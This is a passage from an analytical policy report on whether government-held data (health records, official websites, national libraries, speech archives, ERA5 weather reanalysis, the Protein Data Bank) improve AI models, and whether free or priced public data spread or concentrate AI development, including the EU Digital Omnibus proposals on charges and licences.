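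- In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the project with no results from the model. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), they had not asked anyone to check results for release before the pause, and they have not submitted the project for approval.

The group medConfidential asks how, in that case, the researchers could have talked about success in 2025. That is a fair question about any claim that the model already worked. But one of the original announcements, the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, was more careful, describing training that was still under way and a model that "could transform patient care".

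Foresight has no results to show how accurate such a model is or how much it memorises, but the case does show that protecting the data did not settle who could approve their use. Data protection law would not have covered truly anonymous records, and GPs would have had much weaker grounds to object. Because the records were detailed enough to be useful, they were still personal data, and their original purpose still mattered.

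medConfidential also argues that a model like this should never leave the secure environment, since nobody can check what it has memorised. Researchers could test it there and publish only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That would work well for medical research. It would not give doctors a tool to use with their own patients, unless the environment itself answered their queries, and someone would then have to check that the answers did not reveal other people's records.

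Ali describes a proposal to move control of patient records from clinicians to politicians. If it goes ahead, ministers could approve another project like Foresight without GP practices' agreement, though before releasing the trained model they would still have to show that it did not expose patients.

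## Do government data change what AI models can do?

The claim that government data make AI more capable rests on four premises:

1. The state holds data that developers lack.
2. Developers can use those data at scale.
3. Training on them improves some ability.
4. Nothing cheaper improves that ability as much.

All four premises must hold for the same dataset. A warehouse of undigitised court files may meet the first but fails the second. The UK government's website, gov.uk, meets the second and probably the third but fails the first, because developers copied it long ago.

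Language models and scientific models need separate treatment because much government writing is already on the web, or resembles text that is, while decades of air pressure readings are much harder to find outside government.

### British government websites and statistics

In 2024 the Open Data Institute ran two experiments on what language models get from the UK government. The first tested how much government websites matter. Retraining a large model without those pages would have been very expensive, so the researchers used "machine unlearning", which trains a finished model a little further so that it loses chosen material. They then tested how well the models answered questions a citizen might ask about benefits or tax. The websites were important, though more so for some subjects than others.

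In the second experiment, the researchers asked models for statistics from datasets on data.gov.uk, the portal that has since become the National Data Library. The models correctly referred to those statistics five times in 195 queries. The Open Data Institute blames the way the government publishes the data. The portal describes its datasets in a format called DCAT, which the web archive Common Crawl does not fully support.

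Both results have limits. Unlearning is imprecise, so it can damage knowledge from other sources and miss government information that newspapers and charities have repeated. In the second experiment, a model might have been trained on a table without memorising it, since models tend not to retain figures that appear only once in their training data. The low score is a better argument for letting models look up statistics than for training them on more spreadsheets.

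Newer models know gov.uk quite well. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 models without web search on questions drawn from the site, the same set that Simperl described. A program split each answer into separate claims and scored them:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's claims that the official answer supports. R is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the official answer, capped at 1. Median scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 across models, but means ranged from only 0.75 to 0.87, so a typical answer was nearly right while a minority were badly wrong. For example, a model that scored 0.95 on 85% of questions and zero on the rest would average 0.81, the same as ChatGPT 5.2.

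The program may have scored answers too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest mean even though it made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the official text contained, which is hard to explain if that text supported most of those claims. It is still plausible that the answers were mostly good with occasional failures, which suggests that the government could help more by correcting and testing answers than by supplying text that developers already have.

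### Norway's national library

Norwegian is a better test of the first premise. Publishers must deposit their work with the National Library of Norway, which has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. Most of this text is under copyright, and developers can't simply download it.

In a project called Mímir, the library and two universities measured the value of this text for training AI models, because the culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that they trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. A "base" collection of 40 billion words left out the publishers' books and newspapers, and an "extended" collection of 82 billion words included them. Models trained on either collection processed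 about 256 billion tokens in total, so training repeated the base text more often. The researchers scored the models on 28 tasks, including summarising, translating and answering questions about Norway.

| Text added to the base collection | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| All the publishers' books and newspapers | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
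| Newspapers, and books first written in Norwegian | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Newspapers brought nearly all the benefit, although they contained half as many words as the books. Fiction lowered the average score but made the models' writing more varied, which mostly did not count toward the test scores.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the copyrighted text. The first row compares two models trained from scratch, but only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words came from the publishers. Much of the rest was text in other languages, which the team added to keep the mixture constant. For the other rows, the team trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps, which increased its total training by about 16%. Some of the gain could come from the extra training alone.

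The evidence was weakest for the fourth premise. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a general model by a French company, instead of training from scratch, adding the copyrighted text made very little difference. They suggest two explanations. Mistral 7B may have already been trained on so much text that more hardly helped a model of that size, or its undisclosed training data may have included similar Norwegian material. Either way, a Norwegian developer could get most of the benefit of the library's copyrighted collection by downloading a free foreign model.

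The project also had trouble with the second premise. After seeing the results, some rights holders challenged even the agreements covering the base collection. The team had to remove about a billion words of newspapers before it could release any models. The released models performed about as well as the originals. It can also be unclear which older works are still under copyright. The New York Public Library estimates that around 480,000 American books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but Baack and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out which ones.

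### National models on local tests

A fair comparison between national and general models needs questions that local people wrote, but many tests in smaller languages are translations of American ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on a translated test and on tests written in Nordic and Baltic countries. When the local test covered ordinary school subjects, the two rankings agreed on which model was better in about 94% of pairs. When it covered facts about Sweden, they agreed in only about 75%, though the Swedish test also asked for free answers instead of multiple choice.

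Four publications from 2026 allow comparisons on local material: *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues), *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues), *NorwAI's Large Language Models* and *Inspect India Evals*.

| Test | National model | General models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local exam questions in 91 languages | Apertus-70B (Switzerland): 38.5% | Llama 3.1-70B: 54.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash: 79.7% | Romanou and colleagues |
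| Facts about India, in English | Sarvam 30B (India): 48.7% | Gemma 4 31B: 62.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash: 86.9% | Jain and colleagues |
| The same facts, in Hindi | Sarvam 30B: about 39% | Gemma 4 31B: 66.9% | Jain and colleagues |
| Knowledge of Norway and the world | NorMistral-7B, trained from scratch: 25.4 | Mistral 7B: 43.5 | *NorwAI's Large Language Models* |
| Indian cultural knowledge | Sarvam-M 24B: 60% | Four older open models: 10% to 30% | *Inspect India Evals* |

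The national models do worse in every comparison except the last. That comparison is weak evidence because all its scores are multiples of ten, which suggests the test had very few questions. Sarvam-M is also an adapted version of a Mistral model, so its result is better evidence for building on foreign models than for training from scratch.

Size alone does not explain the gaps. Llama 3.1-70B has as many parameters as Apertus-70B, and Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B, a model of about the same size, in every Indian language tested. Gemini's score on the Indian questions calls for more caution because an earlier step used the same model to write and check them. The Swiss result may partly reflect trouble following instructions. Apertus-70B scored only half a point more than the 8-billion-parameter version, and a test of knowledge alone should have shown a larger difference. The test's makers had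 no obvious reason to be unfair to Apertus, since some of them helped build it.

None of this isolates the effect of government data. Apertus was trained mainly on public web text, and a public supercomputer contributed more to it than public archives did. The Indian government chose Sarvam as one of the developers it would support, but nobody has shown which government datasets, if any, Sarvam's 30B model was trained on. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) adds that Indian developers have no test in common and that most of their results are self-reported. The table does show that public support for a national model does not by itself improve the model's knowledge of the nation.

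### Do general models make national data unnecessary?

Sceptics can argue that general models improve so quickly that a national effort is soon out of date. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that translating medical questions into Swedish lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 1.4, while a small model with 1.2 billion parameters lost 13.8 points. The language barrier seems to affect mainly small models. National efforts can also become outdated. GPT-SW3, an early Swedish model, scored 24.4% on a four-choice knowledge test in *Reading the News* (2026), about what guessing would achieve.

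Developers also have ways to add a language that take fewer resources. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding Welsh to an existing open model, and notes that training the Llama 3.1 family from scratch took 39.3 million processor-hours. Other developers use machine translation to turn English text into training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents such translations for 36 languages. On Norwegian versions of two common-sense and science tests, models trained on the translations eventually scored higher than those trained on original Norwegian text.

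Training on text originally written in Norwegian still gave better results than training on translated text for idioms and for quiz questions from the national broadcaster. Translation can carry over what English writers know, but few of them write about subjects such as Norwegian children's television. *Typhoon-S* (2026) reported a similar split for Thai. A model adapted to Thai beat the similarly sized Qwen3-8B on tests written in Thai, while Qwen seemed to do better on several translated ones.

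Leading models have gaps of this kind too. Romanou and colleagues separated well-documented facts about a region from those found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional terms. The four leading models they tested scored 14.5 points lower on the local facts. For about 14% of the regional questions, none of the 23 models in the full group answered correctly in either English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the most of these failures. *MSQA* (2026) also found that a model's cultural knowledge depends more on what was probably in its training data than on how fluent it is.

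Models may also know more than they can express in a local language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, asked about 80 models both general and local questions, in English and in 13 other languages. They calculated:

knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

The second bracket measures how much worse a model is in the language generally, so subtracting it leaves the benefit of asking about local matters in the local language. For Chinese, the two brackets averaged +0.48 and −0.44, a gap of 0.92. On this scale, that means the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times what language skill alone would predict. The gap was positive in 98% of cases and was larger for Chinese, Arabic and French models in their home languages. This is consistent with models learning local facts from local text, although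 those models differ from others in more than their data.

Speech gives the clearest support for the third premise. The web has far less transcribed speech than text, and public institutions hold a lot of it. In *Whispering in Norwegian*, Kummervold and colleagues (2024) further trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, at the National Library of Norway. Its word error rate fell from 10.4% to 6.6% on one set of recordings and from 6.8% to 2.2% on another. Sweden's national library did the same in 2025 with more than 50,000 hours of Swedish, including parliamentary debates and dialect recordings, and reduced errors by 47% on average. Newer speech systems may have narrowed these gaps, but a recogniser can't learn a dialect without recordings of it, and machine translation can't supply them. The same reasoning supports Bhashini's fieldwork in India.

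The case for training on local law is weaker. Law was one of the hardest subjects in the Indian test. Gemma 4 31B got 50.8% in English, but Sarvam 30B, which specialises in India, got only 31.2%, so specialising did not help. Many of the answers are also exact details, such as the date an amendment took effect, which are better looked up than learned in training.

On balance, the sceptics are right about building national models from scratch, but the data can still be useful. Mímir and both speech projects suggest that a country with unusual data should normally use them to train a strong existing model further, or let the developers of such models do so.

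### ERA5 and weather forecasting

Weather is the best example of public data creating a new kind of AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), backed by 35 states, uses EU money to produce ERA5, an hourly record of the whole atmosphere since 1940. Its grid points are about 31 kilometres apart, and anyone may download the data.

No instrument measured most of those values. Weather stations are scarce over oceans, and satellites measure radiation rather than temperature or wind. ECMWF fills the gaps by "reanalysis". It runs a physical model of the atmosphere forward a few hours to get a first guess, then corrects the guess with the observations, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. For a single temperature, the calculation would be:

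estimate = guess + K × (observation − guess), where K = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_o²)

Here σ_g and σ_o are the typical errors of the guess and the observation. If the model's guess is 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer shows 13°C with a typical error of 1°C, K is 0.8 and the estimate is 12.4°C. ERA5 applies the same principle to millions of linked values. It also uses one version of the physical model for the whole period, so a change in the record is less likely to come from a change in software.

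The result is almost ideal for machine learning. A model learns to predict the state of the atmosphere at 6 p.m. from its state at noon, and nobody has to label the data because the record already contains the 6 p.m. state. To forecast ten days ahead, the model makes 40 predictions in a row, using each one as the input for the next.

Nvidia's FourCastNet (2022), Huawei's Pangu-Weather (2023) and Google DeepMind's GraphCast were all trained on ERA5. Lam and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5 data and found that it beat ECMWF's main physical forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

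Forecasters now use successors to those models every day. ECMWF has run its own AI system, AIFS, alongside its physical model since February 2025, and in July 2025 it added a version that produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather. The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced AI global forecasts in December 2025. It based one of them on GraphCast, an American company's model, and adapted it with its own data. American public forecasts therefore now draw partly on the European public record used to train GraphCast.

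An experiment by Sun and colleagues (2025) directly supports the third premise. They removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from ERA5 and retrained FourCastNet on the rest. The new model couldn't properly forecast the most intense storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, training on strong storms from other basins partly made up for the loss. Old records of rare events are therefore valuable even when they come from another part of the world.

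The fourth premise also looks strong. Researchers are now training models directly on observations, without a reanalysis, but most of those observations also come from public satellites and weather stations. AI forecasts generally still start from a conventional system's estimate of current conditions. ERA5's main weakness is local detail, because its 31-kilometre grid is too coarse to capture a thunderstorm and it is less reliable for rainfall than for pressure. National radar and station records could add some of that detail, which makes the UK's pilot with Met Office data more promising than its modest size suggests.

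### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank, which is not government-run, shows the same thing in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020, largely because journals and funders began requiring scientists to deposit their results in a standard form.

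AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It also compared each protein with related ones in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. Public databases of genetic sequences supplied the data for these comparisons.

Researchers could tell that it worked because they already had a trusted test. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has asked teams to predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. Its main score is:

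GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Each P is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of the true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scores around 90 are comparable to laboratory results.

The archive would be very hard to replace. Its American branch estimates that repeating the experiments would cost about $20 billion. DeepMind added some synthetic data by using an early version of the model to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, then training on the most confident predictions. But that early version first had to be trained on real structures.

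More data does not always make a model much better. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold2 as OpenFold and found that about 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the training set, were enough to get close to its full accuracy. The variety and reliability of the structures seem to matter more than their number, so a country with a modest but very clean dataset could still have something useful for training models.

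AlphaFold 2's successor, AlphaFold 3 (2024), also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules, and open models such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 do similar work. The public archive has less data on how proteins bind to drug molecules, because drug companies keep many of their own structures secret. Since 2025, several of these companies have been training a version of OpenFold3 on those structures by federated learning. For drug design, the first premise is partly reversed, because companies now hold data that the public archive lacks.

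### Which current schemes look similar?

ERA5 and the Protein Data Bank both rest on decades of measurements in a standard form. Both have open terms, which let rival teams try different methods on the same data. And both fields had a clear test of success before the AI arrived, so a good idea was easy to recognise. Few current schemes combine all of this:

| Scheme | Decades of standard measurements | Open terms | Clear test of success |
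|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office pilot, UK | Yes | Not yet decided | Yes, the weather that follows |
| Genesis Mission, US | In some fields, such as fusion | No, access by agreement | Often |
| European Health Data Space | Partly, since hospitals record things differently | No, access by permit | For some tasks, such as finding tumours |
| AIKosh, India | Rarely | For some files | For translation and speech |
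| Industry datasets, China | No, common standards are still in development | Mostly no | Often, as in fault detection |
| Battlefield data, Ukraine | No, though there is a lot of recent footage | No | Yes, whether the software finds the target |

The Met Office comes closest, lacking only a decision about licensing. The Genesis Mission may have equally good measurements in some fields, but it will lose some of the benefit of competition if it admits only a few teams to each. A model built under closed access can still succeed, but its developers have to choose the right method without learning much from other teams' failures.

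Two successes are also a small sample, and both are famous because they worked. Economic statistics share many of the same features, including a long record and an obvious test in next quarter's figures, yet they have produced nothing like AlphaFold. One reason is that there are far fewer of them. GraphCast was trained on about 57,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, each with more than a million grid points, while the United States has only a little over 300 quarterly figures for economic output since 1947. The other reason is that economies change as governments and companies respond to them, and sometimes to the forecasts. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same, so a model can still learn how air moves from a storm in 1985.

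### Where government data matter most and least

Government data probably matter most when they are measurements of the physical world that only a state, or several states together, would pay to collect for decades. Weather is the proven case. Fusion experiments and ocean records are good candidates if the conditions of each measurement were recorded well enough to compare it with the others.

Recorded speech in small languages and dialects comes next. The improvements are large, and as little as a few thousand hours of recordings can be enough to adapt an existing model. Printed text in these languages also helps, particularly local news, though Norway's results suggest that the benefit is smaller when a developer starts from a strong general model.

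Health records could be as valuable as weather data, since no developer can get a whole country's medical histories from the web. But the third premise is largely untested at national scale. Foresight has published no results, and anonymisation can remove the details a model would need.

Government data matter least where the text is in English and already online. Another copy of gov.uk, for example, will not noticeably improve a leading model. A government that wants better answers about official statistics and current legislation should fund a reliable way for models to look them up before it funds any training.

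## Do shared government data spread AI development or concentrate it?

Any number of firms can use the same data at once without depleting it. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, show that this makes wide sharing good for the economy, but that firms may hoard their data for fear that a rival will use it to take their customers. Governments rarely have that fear, so they can share data that a company would keep.

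Equal access to government data does not bring equal benefits, because a developer also needs processors, engineers and usually customers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Chips and staff each came to tens of millions of dollars, with staff making up 29% to 49% of the total. The rest went on other server parts, networking and energy. Free government data would not lower any of these costs.

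Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. A small team can fine-tune a free speech-recognition model on a public archive of dialect recordings, which may be the hardest thing for the team to get. Shared data therefore probably matter more to competition in narrow products than in general chatbots.

### Lower entry costs or a bigger lead?

The argument that free data spread AI development has four premises:

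1. In some markets, getting data is a large part of the cost of entry.
2. Large firms already have similar data, and small firms don't.
3. Small firms can get everything else they need, such as computing power.
4. The new products win customers from established firms, or serve people those firms ignored.

The opposing argument also has four:

1. Data are worth more to a firm with more computing power, staff and customers.
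2. The largest firms have the most of all three.
3. Government data add to what those firms have instead of duplicating it.
4. The extra benefit helps them take customers from smaller rivals, and doesn't just raise their profits.

The two arguments differ most on whether large firms already have similar data. A company whose voice assistant has millions of users gains little from another thousand hours of ordinary English speech, while a start-up might gain a lot. But no company has an equivalent of a national cancer registry, so the firm with the most computing power may well get the most from one.

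### What prices can and can't do

Suppose a dataset is worth 100 to a large firm and 10 to a small one. The government could charge both firms 20, charge neither, or charge only the large one:

| Price | Large firm's gain | Small firm's gain | Gap | Government income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for both | 80 | 0 (doesn't buy) | 80 | 20 |
| Free for both | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 20 for the large firm, free for the small one | 80 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

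Making the data free widens the gap from 80 to 90, but it also lets the small firm use them. Which effect matters more depends on the market. If all customers choose the best model, the wider gap could put the small firm out of business. If the small firm sells to customers the large one ignores, such as Konkani speakers, it mainly needs the data and can survive despite the gap.

Charging only the large firm leaves the smallest gap of the three options and still earns 20. But this works only if the large firm can't get a free copy of the data from someone else, and it narrows the gap by at most the price.

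Other changes can do more to narrow the gap between the two firms. If cheap public computing raised the data's value to the small firm from 10 to 40, free data would leave a gap of 60. This is a good reason to combine data with subsidised processors, as India does. If the large firm already had similar data, so that the new dataset was worth only 5 to it, free access would help the small firm more than the large one.

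### Landsat and gold

The best evidence that public data help new firms comes from gold mining. In 1972 NASA launched the first Landsat satellite, and anyone could buy its images for roughly the cost of copying them. Each image covered an area about 185 kilometres across and showed faults and altered rock, which helped geologists decide where to look for gold.

In *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj (2022) divided the world's land into about 9,500 blocks and compared gold discoveries from 1950 to 1990 before and after each block had a usable satellite image. Some blocks got usable images years later than others, and many of the delays were caused by clouds and technical faults that had little to do with how promising a block was for gold. The images nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries, and new entrants' share of discoveries rose from about 10% to 25%.

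These numbers can support both arguments. If the images had doubled discoveries in a group of regions from 100 to 200, new entrants' discoveries would have risen from 10 to 50 and established firms' from 90 to 150. The established firms' lead would have grown from 80 discoveries to 100, even as their share fell from 90% to 75%. Market concentration is measured by shares, so by that measure the images made the industry less concentrated.

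This is probably because the large mining companies already had survey data and experienced geologists, so they learned less from the images. A small company could use the images to rule out most of a region before paying for an expedition.

Three things limit how far this applies to AI. Building a general AI model takes thousands of processors, far more than the geologist and photographs a small mining company needed. A developer who finds a good use for public data also can't stop others from copying the idea, whereas a company that finds gold can usually claim the site. Finally, a small mining company could sell its find to a large one that had the money to dig. AI start-ups can similarly sell themselves or license their models, but if large firms buy most of the successful ones, the industry could end up just as concentrated.

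The result should therefore apply best to data that help a firm search, such as records of which materials or drug targets look promising, but it provides little evidence about pretraining a general language model.

Landsat also provides evidence on the effect of price. Its images later cost thousands of dollars each under private management, then became cheaper, and have been free since 2008. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examined about 24,000 publications that used the images. It found that cheaper and less restricted access led to more and better research, and particularly helped scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions. Like the small firm in the example, these scientists would have had the most trouble paying. However, they were competing to publish, and a scientist at a leading university doesn't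 drive others out of business by publishing more.

### Police video and Chinese face recognition

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied an AI industry directly in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. Chinese police forces hire companies to build face-recognition systems, and a company that wins a contract often gets access to street-camera video. The researchers asked whether that video also helped the company build products for private customers.

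The economists searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that went to face-recognition firms. They used each police agency's capacity to collect video to estimate how much came with its contracts. They then sorted the firms' registered software by intended customer and compared how output changed after data-rich and data-scarce contracts. This helps separate the effect of the video from that of the money, experience and prestige that any police contract brings.

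Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than firms with data-scarce ones, because a firm can use the same data, or a model trained on it, for more than one product. For example, a system trained to match faces on a crowded street can also recognise staff in an office building. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and moving data, which suggests that they were handling large amounts of it.

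The study is stronger evidence that government data can change what firms build than that they change an industry's structure, because it didn't measure concentration. The data also went only to firms that won contracts, and a winner's rivals didn't get the same video. The policy would have helped a few firms pull ahead if they won most of the data-rich contracts, but it could have helped young firms challenge older ones if many of them won their first contracts this way.

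The result probably applies to other AI that needs data few private firms can collect, such as Ukraine's drone footage. It applies less well to chatbots, whose developers can get most of their text elsewhere. The benefit also depends on whether companies may reuse the data or the model. A European permit to use health data covers only a stated purpose, so a company permitted to train a cancer model couldn't simply use the same records for its next product.

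### Evidence from newer AI

Weather forecasting supports both arguments. Free data let one researcher compete with a very large company for a while, but the company then used more computing power to produce a more detailed forecast. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) describes a global model trained on the free ERA5 dataset in less than a week on a single processor. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's later model, used the same data and a similar design, but its grid was four times finer in each direction and it took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's chips.

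Weather forecasting didn't necessarily become more concentrated. A few public agencies had long dominated global forecasts because they owned the supercomputers that physical models need. AI models need much less computing to produce each forecast, so more organisations can now produce their own, including those that could never have trained a model.

Free data can also be a weak basis for a business. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2022) surveyed AI start-ups for *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* and found that those with their own exclusive training data were more likely to get venture capital. The survey doesn't prove that the data attracted the investors, since better companies may be better at getting both data and money. But investors have reason to care whether data are exclusive, because a start-up that has only public data can't stop competitors from using the same data. Public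 data probably help a start-up most when the company adds something of its own, such as corrections from its customers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a national data commons made AI development more or less concentrated. A government could make this much easier to measure by releasing similar datasets at different times and recording which firms use them. Researchers could then compare new products and market shares before and after each release, much as Nagaraj did for gold exploration.

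### The EU's plan to charge very large firms more

The European Commission wants public bodies to be able to treat very large companies differently. The Digital Omnibus, whose proposals on personal data have had far more attention, would also move the EU's open data rules into the Data Act and add two powers:

- *Higher charges.* Article 32q(6) would let public bodies charge "very large enterprises" more than other users.
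- *Special terms.* Article 32r(4) would let public bodies set different conditions for these companies, which could include limits on what they use the data for.

At present most public bodies must provide data for free or charge only marginal costs, such as those of copying or anonymisation. The new charges could also cover collecting, producing and storing the data, plus a "reasonable return on investment". Whether a company had to pay would depend partly on its economic power or ability to acquire data, and on whether it was a gatekeeper, the EU's legal term for a company that runs an especially important digital platform. The Commission designated seven gatekeepers in 2023 and 2024, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, but could still count as very large enterprises under the other criteria.

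The Commission's reasons closely match the argument that free data concentrate AI development. They appear in the introduction to the draft law, which the Council of the EU largely preserves in its May compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission says that start-ups and smaller firms struggle to reuse public data, while a few very large companies have huge stores of data and the technology to profit from them. Giving everyone the same terms could therefore strengthen companies that are already dominant.

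#### Support for the charges, opposition to the terms

Open Future, a European think tank that has long warned that open resources can favour the powerful, agrees with much of this. In its *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025), Paul Keller supports the higher charges, partly because demand from AI companies is raising costs for institutions that offer large collections. Keller opposes the special terms, arguing that they would add legal complexity and are not needed to make large companies pay.

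In *The Digital Omnibus and open data*, COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, explains the legal problem with restricting only some users. An open licence gives everyone the same permissions. If a public body limits what some users may do, the licence is no longer open, and projects that accept only open licences can't use the data. Wikidata, for example, requires a licence with no conditions. Datasets with different terms would also be harder to combine.

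The proposal could also hurt small companies, which it is meant to help. A start-up that now recognises a standard licence at a glance might have to study new terms for every dataset, or ask an understaffed public body for permission. More than 30 organisations made this point in COMMUNIA's *Open letter* (2026). EIFL, a non-profit that works with libraries, also asks legislators in *Protect access to Europe’s public sector data* to allow different prices but not different licences.

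Special terms for very large companies could also be looser than the standard ones. A contributor to *Non-CRA* (2025), a discussion on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list, pointed out that a public body could require everyone to credit the source and share their improvements, then let a very large company pay to avoid those duties. This would raise money but give the company a freedom that its smaller rivals lacked.

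#### Why it is hard to charge for an open file

COMMUNIA and Open Future want public bodies to charge for delivering data but keep the licence open. For example, a weather service could charge Google for a fast connection to its live forecasts and let small firms connect for free. This should work well for data that change constantly, because an hour-old copy is a poor substitute.

Charging large companies for data would work badly for an archive. If a court service charged Google for a million old rulings under an open licence, Google could lawfully get the same files from a university or a small company that had downloaded them for free, and one copy is enough for pretraining. Preventing this would require a ban on passing the files to large companies, a condition of the sort that COMMUNIA and Open Future oppose. A government therefore has to choose between an open archive and an effective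 charge. For most text, I think it should choose the open archive, because the charge would bring in little compared with the trouble it would cause other users.

The charges would also be too small to change the balance between companies. The draft ties them to the cost of the data plus a reasonable return, regardless of what the data are worth to the buyer. If a dataset costs €2 million a year to maintain, the entire bill would be negligible for a company the size of Alphabet. The money could still matter a lot to the museum or agency that maintains the data.

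Some of the most useful data would stay free for everyone. Article 32q(7) exempts publicly funded research data from charges, along with most of the EU's "high-value datasets", which include weather, maps and official statistics. If legal and court data are added to the high-value datasets, as planned, public bodies will have less data they can charge large companies for.

#### What the Council and Parliament have done

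| Date | Text | Special terms for very large enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission's proposal | Allowed |
| May 2026 | Council presidency's compromise | Kept, and extended to state-controlled companies such as some transport operators |
| June 2026 | Draft report by Parliament's lead negotiators | Left unchanged |
| June 2026 | Draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee | Kept, with protection for researchers, non-commercial users and open knowledge projects |
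| Summer 2026 | Amendments from the Socialists, liberals, Greens and Left | Deleted |
| Summer 2026 | Amendment from the centre-right EPP | Replaced by higher charges alone |

The Council's May text also kept the higher charges and let each country refine the definition of a very large enterprise. The presidency's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), left these parts unchanged. Later that month, the presidency withdrew the whole package from a meeting of ambassadors because too few governments supported it, according to Tar's *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (2026). The May text is a reasonable guide to the governments' views on public data, but the wording may have changed before they agreed their common position in October.

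COMMUNIA's *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026) criticised Parliament's lead negotiators for ignoring the licensing problem. Its *JURI rapporteur tries to save open government data* (2026) called the legal affairs draft contradictory because it would make open licences the default but still allow special terms for some users. *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technology, describes the amendments that followed, which were much closer to what COMMUNIA wanted.

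The five groups behind those amendments have a large majority in Parliament, so Parliament may well vote to drop the special terms and keep the higher charges. But individual members' amendments don't bind their groups, and after a vote Parliament would have to negotiate with the Council.

Even if the charges become law, their effect will depend on 27 governments. The Commission told them they could write their own fee lists and that it had no plans for guidelines, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a set of written replies from February. A company might therefore count as very large in one country but not in another.

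#### Exclusive scanning deals

The same law could affect concentration more through its rules on exclusive agreements. When a company pays to scan a library's books, the library may promise not to let others reuse the scans for a time. Only that company then benefits from the scans, whereas free files are at least available to both large and small firms. Under EU law, the exclusive period should "in general" not exceed ten years, but COMMUNIA estimates that about two million public-domain books are still under such restrictions.

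Parliament's lead negotiators want a firm limit of ten years, or five for gatekeepers, with renewal only in exceptional cases. COMMUNIA would ban renewals because the company has had a chance to recover its scanning costs. The Council's May text keeps the looser wording. A strict limit seems better for AI developers because it would give them access to books that someone has already paid to digitise.

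### Do permits and closed systems favour large firms?

The cost of applying can shut out a small firm even when the data are free. In the earlier example, suppose each firm has to spend 15 on lawyers and paperwork to get a permit. The large firm still gains 85, but the small firm doesn't apply because the data are worth only 10 to it. Waiving a fee won't help the small firm unless the government also makes applying much cheaper.

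Waiting has a similar effect. A start-up that spends €40,000 a month on staff would spend €320,000 during the eight months that a European health permit normally takes. Its staff could do other work in the meantime, but a large company has many more projects to move people to. Cost-based fees are also a bigger burden for small firms, because preparing a set of records costs about the same whoever asks for them, though very small firms may get a discount. The Commission says the Omnibus doesn't change the health scheme's fees, so the new power to charge large companies more would probably not apply there.

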